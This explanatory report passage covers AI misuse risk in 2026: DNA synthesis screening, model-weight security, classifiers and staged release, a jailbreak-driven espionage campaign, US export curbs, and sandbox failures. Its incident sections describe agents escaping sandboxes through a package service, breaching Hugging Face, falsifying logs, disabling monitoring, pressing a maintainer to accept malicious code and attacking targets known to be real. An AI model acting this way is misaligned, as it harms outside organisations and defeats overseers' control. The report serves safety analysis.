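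Small suppliers may struggle more than large ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench established companies, and recommend expanding the market for outside screening services so that newcomers don't have to build their own systems. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and that its funding is uncertain. If NIST fell behind, suppliers could be using verified software that had not kept up with new design tools.

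Partial coverage is the more serious objection, since an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins put the American share of world synthetic DNA purchases at 30% to 40%, and cite an estimate that the federal government funds 75% of American life-science research. If federally funded buyers also made 75% of American purchases, NSTM-6 would directly cover 23% to 30% of purchases worldwide. The true share is probably lower, because privately funded drug companies buy a lot of DNA.

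The policy could still influence many other orders. A foreign supplier that wants federally funded customers has to meet the American standard, and may find it simpler to screen all its customers. Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to the industry consortium and say they screen. But China, which has about 34% of the world's suppliers according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, has no national screening policy.

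Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a particular dangerous order, a supplier chosen at random would have a 72% chance of recognising it. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid that risk by ordering from one of them.

Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This may conflict with certification, because the information honest buyers need about which suppliers are certified also reveals which are not. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove the conflict within a country, but an attacker could still look for a supplier abroad.

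## Restricting who can obtain and use a powerful model

An AI developer can decide who may hold or use a model, and so can act earlier than a DNA supplier, which can refuse orders one at a time. People often call this containment, but the word has several meanings.

### Three meanings of containment

In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "containment" to mean a society's ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology. Others use the word more narrowly for limits on who can hold or use a particular model. It can also mean confinement, which limits what a model can reach while it runs.

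A model can be well contained in one of these senses and badly contained in another:

| | Society's control | Who can hold or use the model | What the running model can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | Weak, since nobody can recall the copies | Anyone | Whatever the person running it allows |
| Filtered public service | Stronger, since the developer can withdraw it and a government can try to force it to | Customers can use it; only the developer holds the weights | The developer and the customer each set some limits |
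| Model kept in-house | Depends on whether outsiders know it exists | Employees, unless someone steals the weights | Whatever the developer allows |

Keeping a model in-house prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still cause harm while its developer tests it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and stricter checks on customers would not have stopped them.

### Protecting the weights from theft

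Limits on customers achieve little if someone can steal the weights. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, identified about 38 ways to attack a developer's security. In most cases a single weakness could be enough. They proposed five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional criminals who make a moderate effort and look for easy targets.
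3. Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

The step from level 3 to level 4 is large. About a dozen of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for states, and experts disagree widely about what states can do.

Nevo and colleagues' immediate recommendations were to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and let fewer people use them. They also recommended that developers watch for insider threats and hire outside specialists to attempt a realistic theft. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running, is harder to implement. Most of these steps would take about a year. They judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the strongest attackers, and that the necessary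 measures might take five years, until about 2029.

Restricting access to a powerful model slows down research. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Moving the weights into a guarded data centre makes theft harder, but a researcher who wants to try an idea may then have to wait for permission or for time on a shared machine.

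Limiting how fast data can leave the data centre also has a drawback. It protects a widely used model much less than an internal one, because serving more users requires a higher limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry answers to about 500 users at once, if each received 50 tokens a second at five bytes per token. Serving 500,000 simultaneous users would require a thousand times that capacity, and a thief who could use all of it would copy the weights in about four and a half hours.

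RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design for running finished models, with one-way data links and tight physical security. RAND says developers could build it with existing technology. But the software would be fixed and connections to the outside limited, so RAND recommends it mainly for pilot projects, national security and emergency response. It would be very poorly suited to a research team that changes its code every day. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt at detailed requirements for level 5, aims for rules that developers can update and that interfere less with productivity.

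Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect the techniques used to train it. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some techniques can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival with enough computing power could use these techniques to train a similar model without stealing anything from the data centre.

Developers disclose little that would let outsiders judge their security. In May 2025 Anthropic said its strengthened protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states, which corresponds roughly to level 3. The speaker in *Security* says developers' actual levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". None of the four outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 is about weight theft. A developer could give much better evidence by hiring a team to try to steal the weights and publishing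 the team's budget, the time it had and how far it got.

### Staged release, filters and identity checks

In a staged release, a developer first gives a new model to a small group, then widens access as it learns how people use the model and how well the safeguards work. The developer can also restrict some abilities permanently.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The two share an underlying model, so someone who stole Fable's weights would have roughly what Mythos users have. Releasing Fable, the safer version, therefore doesn't reduce how closely Anthropic has to guard the weights.

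Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters as smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that Anthropic deliberately sets to block many requests that are probably harmless. This creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin, because a user who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only this harmless material. A user with a narrow jailbreak may get further and obtain one kind of dangerous help. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

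OpenAI checks answers as the model writes them and, in risky cases, can pause an answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). A flagged answer can also prompt a review of the customer's other conversations. Weeks of activity may reveal a purpose that isn't clear from a single dual-use question. Before the preview, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but this figure doesn't show how many remained.

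As with Fable and Mythos, most customers cannot use the full capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had already used tiered access with GPT-5.5. Claw Times describes standard safeguards for general users, more precise safeguards for verified defensive work, and a specially trained, more permissive model for a smaller set of partners. GPT-6 Cyber appears to be the newer generation's equivalent of that permissive model.

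These tiers depend on the developer knowing who its customers are. A company can check a few dozen partners carefully, but not hundreds of millions of users. An identity check also shows only who opened an account, not what that person intends to do or whether someone else has since taken it over.

### What account monitoring caught in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by attackers who got past a model's refusals. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

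The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. Claude might spend one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and then a person would spend two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

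Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the campaign, closed accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

By then a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. If a handful means four or five, the group broke into about one in seven of its targets. There is also evidence that it had passed its access to other teams. Closing the accounts ended Claude's help but couldn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims were at least as important. Anthropic's account gives no start date for the campaign, so it is impossible to tell how long the monitoring took to detect it.

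Monitoring may also be only part of the reason the damage was limited. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything it produced. A more reliable model would remove that obstacle. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it could not tell whether the group continued with another company's model.

Anthropic now requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Investigators can then review earlier conversations when something suspicious appears, but customers give up some privacy.

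### How the US government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary process through which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of cyber abilities. The order specifically does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

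Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic under export law not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

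Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will use an item. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited this risk in his letter. But Anthropic says he gave no details, and the department did not publish a benchmark score or other technical threshold that the models had crossed.

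The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, foreign intelligence agencies could have got everything this bypass offered elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but an outside laboratory with the Amazon report could check it by repeating the tests.

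The order also rested on a disputed view of what counts as an export. A foreign user who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on large numbers of Fable's answers, which is called distillation. That reply seems weak, because the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct some of its source code. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global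 (2026).

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after finding that suitable safeguards were in place. He withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

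Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 partners, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". The preview began on 26 June. After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI scheduled the public release for 9 July. A source told Axios that the government had given the company the go-ahead, but a White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

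OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but it agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline. The government did not publish, in either case, the test result a model would need before it could be released. Developers therefore could not prepare for the test, and outsiders could not tell whether officials had applied the same standard to both companies.

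Anthropic has proposed judging jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. The first criterion would have been especially useful in June, because officials would have had to compare Fable with models that foreign users already had.

### How much time a restriction buys

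Restrictions on closed models lose much of their effect once a downloadable model can do the same things. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months overall, and two leading Chinese models trail by an estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks. Haigh cited a similar AISI range of four to six months.

Four months can be valuable to defenders if they get the restricted model first. They can use it to find flaws and fix them before attackers have an equivalent tool. But a fix protects only the machines whose owners install it. The following invented example assumes that defenders find a flaw on the first day and that a month has 30 days:

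| Time to write the fix | Pace of installation | Still vulnerable after four months | Still vulnerable after seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Half the remaining machines every 30 days | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 90 days | Half the remaining machines every 30 days | 50% | 6% |
| 30 days | Half the remaining machines every 180 days | 71% | 50% |

In the best case, a company with 200 affected machines would still have about 25 vulnerable ones after four months and three after seven. This would make a mass attack much less profitable, but a determined intruder may need only one vulnerable machine. The last row better describes a hospital that can't easily take its equipment out of service. Such organisations benefit most from help installing fixes and little from a longer list of flaws.

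Trump's June order addressed part of this problem by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, and by telling officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. The suspension of Mythos worked against the same goal, because even the first partners to regain access lost 14 days, or about 12% of a four-month lead.

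Biological defences take longer because defenders usually have nothing to install in advance. They may not know which agent an attacker will choose, and each vaccine or drug must be developed, tested for safety, manufactured and distributed. The first widely authorised COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Broader measures such as better indoor ventilation or stocks of protective equipment work against many agents, but they require large-scale construction and purchasing. Even the new American DNA screening policy needs about 11 months to take full effect, by which time a four-to-seven-month lead would have run out.

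If developers restrict each new generation of models at first, defenders can always work with tools several months ahead of the ones attackers can download. This lead matters a great deal in cybersecurity, because a better model can find the flaws that attackers would exploit with a weaker one. In biology, the absolute level of ability matters more. Once a downloadable model can give a novice serious help with a known pathogen, it can always do so, and a better closed model does not make people immune to it. Restriction can postpone that point only if open-weight developers also limit what their models can do, for example by removing dangerous material from their training data.

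### The case for openness

Restricting access also has drawbacks for defenders. OpenAI argued during the GPT-5.6 preview that government-controlled access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and international partners. A small team that maintains widely used free software may need a powerful model as much as a bank does, but is less likely to be on a list of trusted partners.

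Depending on a closed service is also a risk. An organisation that had built its security work around Fable lost access to the model within hours on 12 June, for reasons unrelated to its conduct. With a downloaded model, it could have continued working and would not have had to let a developer store its data for 30 days. This argument is particularly strong outside the United States, where customers had no say in the decision.

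Open weights also let outside researchers study how a model works, repeat one another's experiments and test safeguards without asking a company for permission. Much of the evidence about whether dangerous knowledge can be removed from a model comes from models that researchers could train or modify themselves.

The argument for releasing a model's weights is strongest when the model adds little to what people can already download. Keeping such a model closed would deprive honest users without hindering attackers much. The argument is much weaker for the first model that can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, because a developer can't take back weights it has released, but can release a closed model later, once defences have improved or similar models are available. Testing each model before release against the best existing open-weight model, with safeguards removed from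 both, would show which case applies.

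## Confining a model while it is trained and tested

Confinement, or limiting what a running model can reach, matters especially in cyber tests, because testers often switch off the model's safeguards and tell it to break into something.

### Why agents are hard to confine

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) defined confinement as restricting an ordinary computer program while it runs so that it can't pass information to any program except the one that called it. For example, a company that uses an outside program to process its payroll doesn't want that program to send the data elsewhere. An AI agent could leak data too, but it can also attack the systems it reaches. Confining it therefore means limiting its actions as well as its messages, usually by running it in an isolated environment called a sandbox.

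An agent needs tools, and each tool is a possible way out of confinement, whereas a payroll program can do its work with almost no connections. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes a research environment where agents could have a command line, a browser and a way to install software, and where the network rules varied by task.

An agent also looks for another route when the first one fails. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open, though OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. A conventional program would have stopped with an error message, but the agent kept working and eventually tried and failed to get onto the internet.

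Such tasks played a large part in the Hugging Face attack. The test that led to it had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Running many agents can make at least one escape likely, even when each agent has only a small chance of escaping. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. In a hypothetical case where each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If that agent can tell the others how it got out, they don't have to find the route themselves.

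### What a sandbox needs

| Requirement | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No unintended network route | An agent reaching real targets | Testers must prepare software and reference material in advance |
| Narrow permissions | An agent using one compromised service to control others | Administrators must set permissions for each task, and their mistakes block legitimate work |
| No live credentials | An agent logging in to real accounts | Testers must build convincing fake accounts and services |
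| Separation between agents | One agent's discovery spreading to the rest | Each agent needs its own copy of shared services |
| Complete logs | Harm that nobody notices or can reconstruct | Storage and many hours of review |
| A person able to intervene | A known problem continuing | Staff on call day and night, and false alarms that halt expensive runs |
| A check before the test | An open connection or a real target going unnoticed | A delay before every test |

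The first requirement also covers indirect routes. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that had internet access and delivered software packages.

Keeping live credentials out of the sandbox helps only if the agent stays inside it. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. In biology, the equivalent would be a working account with a DNA supplier or a login for laboratory equipment.

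Agents must not be able to alter the logs. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records, but investigators are safest with a copy that no agent can change.

Testers should check the tasks as well as the network before a test. They need to confirm that each task has a solution and that no fictional target shares its name with a real company. They have to repeat the name check before every run, because people register new web addresses all the time.

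### Open connections at a contractor

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems at a total of three organisations. All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, which also assessed GPT-6 Astra.

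Claude was supposed to attack fictional companies on simulated networks, and Anthropic told it in the instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the other company involved. Neither company noticed until Anthropic's review in late July, although the earliest incident dated from April.

The harm differed between the three models involved:

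- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

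Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

Checking a sample of the transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs. Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts, or about 1,410, would have had a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

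Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That fairly describes how Claude reached real companies, but does not fully explain what it did next. In all four runs involving Opus 4.7, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that someone had staged them. The internal model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

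Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its engineers invented a company name for one test without realising it matched a real web domain. The test's instructions gave addresses inside the simulation, but in a handful of runs, models attacked the real domain instead. Irregular says most frontier models could easily have broken into the real domain because it lacked several common protections.

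An Irregular spokesperson told The Record that the three developers' incidents were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In its post, Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different one. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's post also omits the total number of incidents. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer too. ITPro also reported that every incident revealed up to then involved Irregular's environment, but the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own research environment.

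### The risk that contractors add

When several developers hire the same contractor, one mistake can affect them all. Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all got onto the internet through tests run by one contractor, Irregular. A developer whose own data centre was secure could still have had this problem.

Using a contractor also divides responsibility. Anthropic wrote in the instructions that there was no internet access, while Irregular supplied the environment that had it. Either company could have tested the connection or watched the logs more closely, but each could assume the other had done so. Irregular now plans to document every test's setup and assumptions with its customers. People can misunderstand documents, so it would be safer for both companies to also try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each test.

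Irregular typically has only about 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations. It says monitoring is difficult because most existing tools flag the attacks a model is supposed to make. The unwanted attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Developers could avoid these risks by doing all the testing themselves, but they would lose the independence that makes outside tests credible. Anthropic also says contractors offer a wider range of scenarios than it could build alone. Improving the checks on contractors therefore seems better than doing without contractors.

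### Sandboxes that ran as planned

In the July 2026 incident, AISI had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability, according to its *Incident Report*. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as intended, and no agent tried to break out of it.

AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

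In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and pressed a human maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

The AISI test did not restrict what agents could do online and had no monitoring designed to watch it as it ran. A general security alarm revealed the activity after about three days, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. Some task instructions were also wrong and led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without exceeding their limits. These errors are only a partial explanation, since agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

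In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had intended to keep its agents off the internet and prevent them from communicating with agents working on other tasks. The agents got around both restrictions through the package service, using previously unknown flaws. Permissions were also broad, because many research tasks shared one login for that service.

However, OpenAI had received several warnings:

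- In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the package service, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. The investigation later identified the agents as responsible.

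OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling the July problem did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed the warning signs and failed to act on them.

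About 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of the worker processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, when agents were attacking its own research systems.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many agents already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found them. OpenAI says the agents were mainly searching for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have prevented the attack.

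The attack also shows why confinement matters during training, since a gap in a sandbox can affect how a model behaves even after engineers close it. The internal model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier message board and internet route were available. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that agents shared data with each other without permission more often as training continued.

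On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

### Misconfiguration or a weak design

| Case | What agents should not have reached | Main requirements missing | Known result | Did the setup match the plan? |
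|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at Irregular | The internet | No unintended network route; a check before the test | Breaches at three organisations | No |
| Meta and OpenAI at Irregular | The internet | The same | Attacks on outside organisations | No |
| AISI | AISI's own systems | Narrow permissions online; monitoring during the test | Failed attacks on real people and projects | Yes, apart from some task instructions |
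| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The internet and agents on other tasks | No indirect network route; separation; staff who recognised the danger | Breach of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research systems | Largely |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Parts of the internet outside the filter's limits | No unintended network route | A query to an outside chatbot | A filter was in place, but an agent got past it |

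Careful checks would solve most of the problem if all the incidents had been misconfigurations like those at Irregular. The models there needed only basic techniques, and a short connection test before each run could have revealed the open route.

The other cases are more worrying because they suggest that an agent may defeat any one barrier. AISI chose its settings deliberately, and they had been acceptable for earlier, less capable models. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that no checklist could have named in advance. The most extensive damage came from OpenAI's sandbox, which had more barriers than the tests at Irregular. A developer should therefore arrange the barriers so that an agent that defeats any one of them still can't reach a real target.

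OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The attack was unusual in scale, but agents had already found unauthorised routes to the internet in May and June, and another did so in September.

### Realistic tests and isolated tests

Irregular and AISI both justify allowing internet access on the grounds that real attackers have it. An agent without it can't look up a newly published flaw or download a tool, so it may appear less capable than it is. A developer that relied on such a result might release the model with too few safeguards.

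An agent with internet access can harm real people, and a realistic test makes it more likely to mistake them for part of the simulation. Test designers include convincing details on purpose, so a realistic company website is not clear evidence that the company exists. Telling an agent that everything is simulated adds to the danger if the statement is false.

Clear instructions are the easiest improvement to make. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone online if its instructions had stated which systems it could attack. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. But if 700 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction still leaves seven. AISI is right that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not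 to test its boundaries.

Testers can often provide what an agent needs without an open internet connection. They can supply saved copies of web pages and software, or send requests through a gateway that permits only approved destinations. They could also run two separate tests, one measuring full cyber ability with the safeguards off and no internet access, and the other studying how the model behaves online with its safeguards on. Neither would show exactly how well a model without safeguards could use the internet in an attack, so testers would have to report the first result as a minimum. This limitation is reasonable to accept because testers can't undo a breach, whereas they can repeat a test that underestimated a model.

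### What changed, and who has checked

OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the internal model. It now requires high-risk agents to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network restrictions. These agents can use only an approved store of saved internet content.

OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to all work in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. A pause within an hour would have been soon enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to get from one worker process to administrator access across several groups of servers.

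That depends on the monitor recognising the danger. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would recognise a new kind of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents put a lot of effort into falsifying records of their actions but little into disguising their reasoning, which offers some independent support for monitoring that reasoning.

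Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its contractors. AISI is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and staff must now justify internet access for each test. Irregular disabled the affected test and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security.

Outsiders have examined the incidents more than the fixes. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, but its planned fixes were outside their scope, and they did not see its technical report before publication. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's side of the investigation. METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes OpenAI made after their summer pilot.

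Anthropic and AISI each said they were arranging a review by METR, so one small organisation would be examining incidents at all three. Anthropic proposed giving METR all the transcripts and some access to the models. METR wants investigators to check whether a developer's remedies would reliably address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

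The incident on 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its plan, shows that the company was training a capable agent before its network restrictions could contain it. OpenAI was still introducing some of the new controls, so the incident doesn't prove that the finished system would fail.

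## Stopping a model and responding when confinement fails

If an agent gets out of its sandbox, the developer has to stop it, work out what it did, warn the people affected and decide whether to start again. Staff can easily get these decisions wrong under pressure. In June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue although they knew agents had set up an unauthorised message board. A plan written beforehand could have listed such a board as a reason to stop the test.

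### What to settle in advance

A plan needs triggers that staff can recognise without judging how serious they are, such as a gap in the monitoring or a connection from the sandbox to an address that isn't on an approved list. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Staff might therefore never receive an alert, so they should also halt the work if the monitor stops reporting.

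The plan must also name who can order a stop. In an invented example, a training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each. A one-hour pause would cost $200,000, and a two-week pause about $67 million. An on-call engineer could reasonably have authority to pause the run for an hour, since even 50 false alarms would cost only $10 million. A longer stop could require approval from someone senior, as long as the run stays paused until that person decides.

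A developer can stop a model's training, testing, internal use or public service. Halting a training run leaves saved copies of the model that employees can still use. Closing the public service keeps customers from misusing the model but doesn't stop agents in the company's own research environment. The plan should therefore stop the activity that poses the danger and every other activity that relies on the barrier that failed.

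Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test could have kept running on other people's machines after Anthropic stopped the model. Someone has to remove such software and notify the owners of the affected machines.

Before shutting down the affected machines, staff should copy the logs and anything held only in memory to a place that agents can't alter. They should also keep the exact version of the model involved, because further training could change the behaviour they need to study. They then have to cancel every password and access key the agents held or found. If a key belongs to another organisation, only that organisation can cancel it, which is one reason to warn it quickly.

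### Hosted models and copied weights

A developer can stop a hosted model because it runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. They can end its processes, reject new requests and block access to the stored weights. Anthropic cut off all customers in this way when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

Nobody can centrally shut down a model whose weights others have copied, because each copy runs without the developer. If 1,000 organisations had downloaded a model and 990 deleted it on request, ten would still have it, and each could make more copies. The developer also could not confirm the deletions.

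After a model is stolen or openly released, stopping the developer's own service would still prevent misuse by its customers, but not by anyone who has a copy. The response therefore has to concentrate on protecting potential targets. The developer can tell software makers which flaws the model finds, give defenders access to an equally capable model, and warn DNA suppliers about the kinds of orders to expect.

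### The pauses of 2026

| Stop | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level | Internal Astra work that fell short of strengthened controls | Until the work met them | Meeting the controls |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Stronger safeguards, in general terms |
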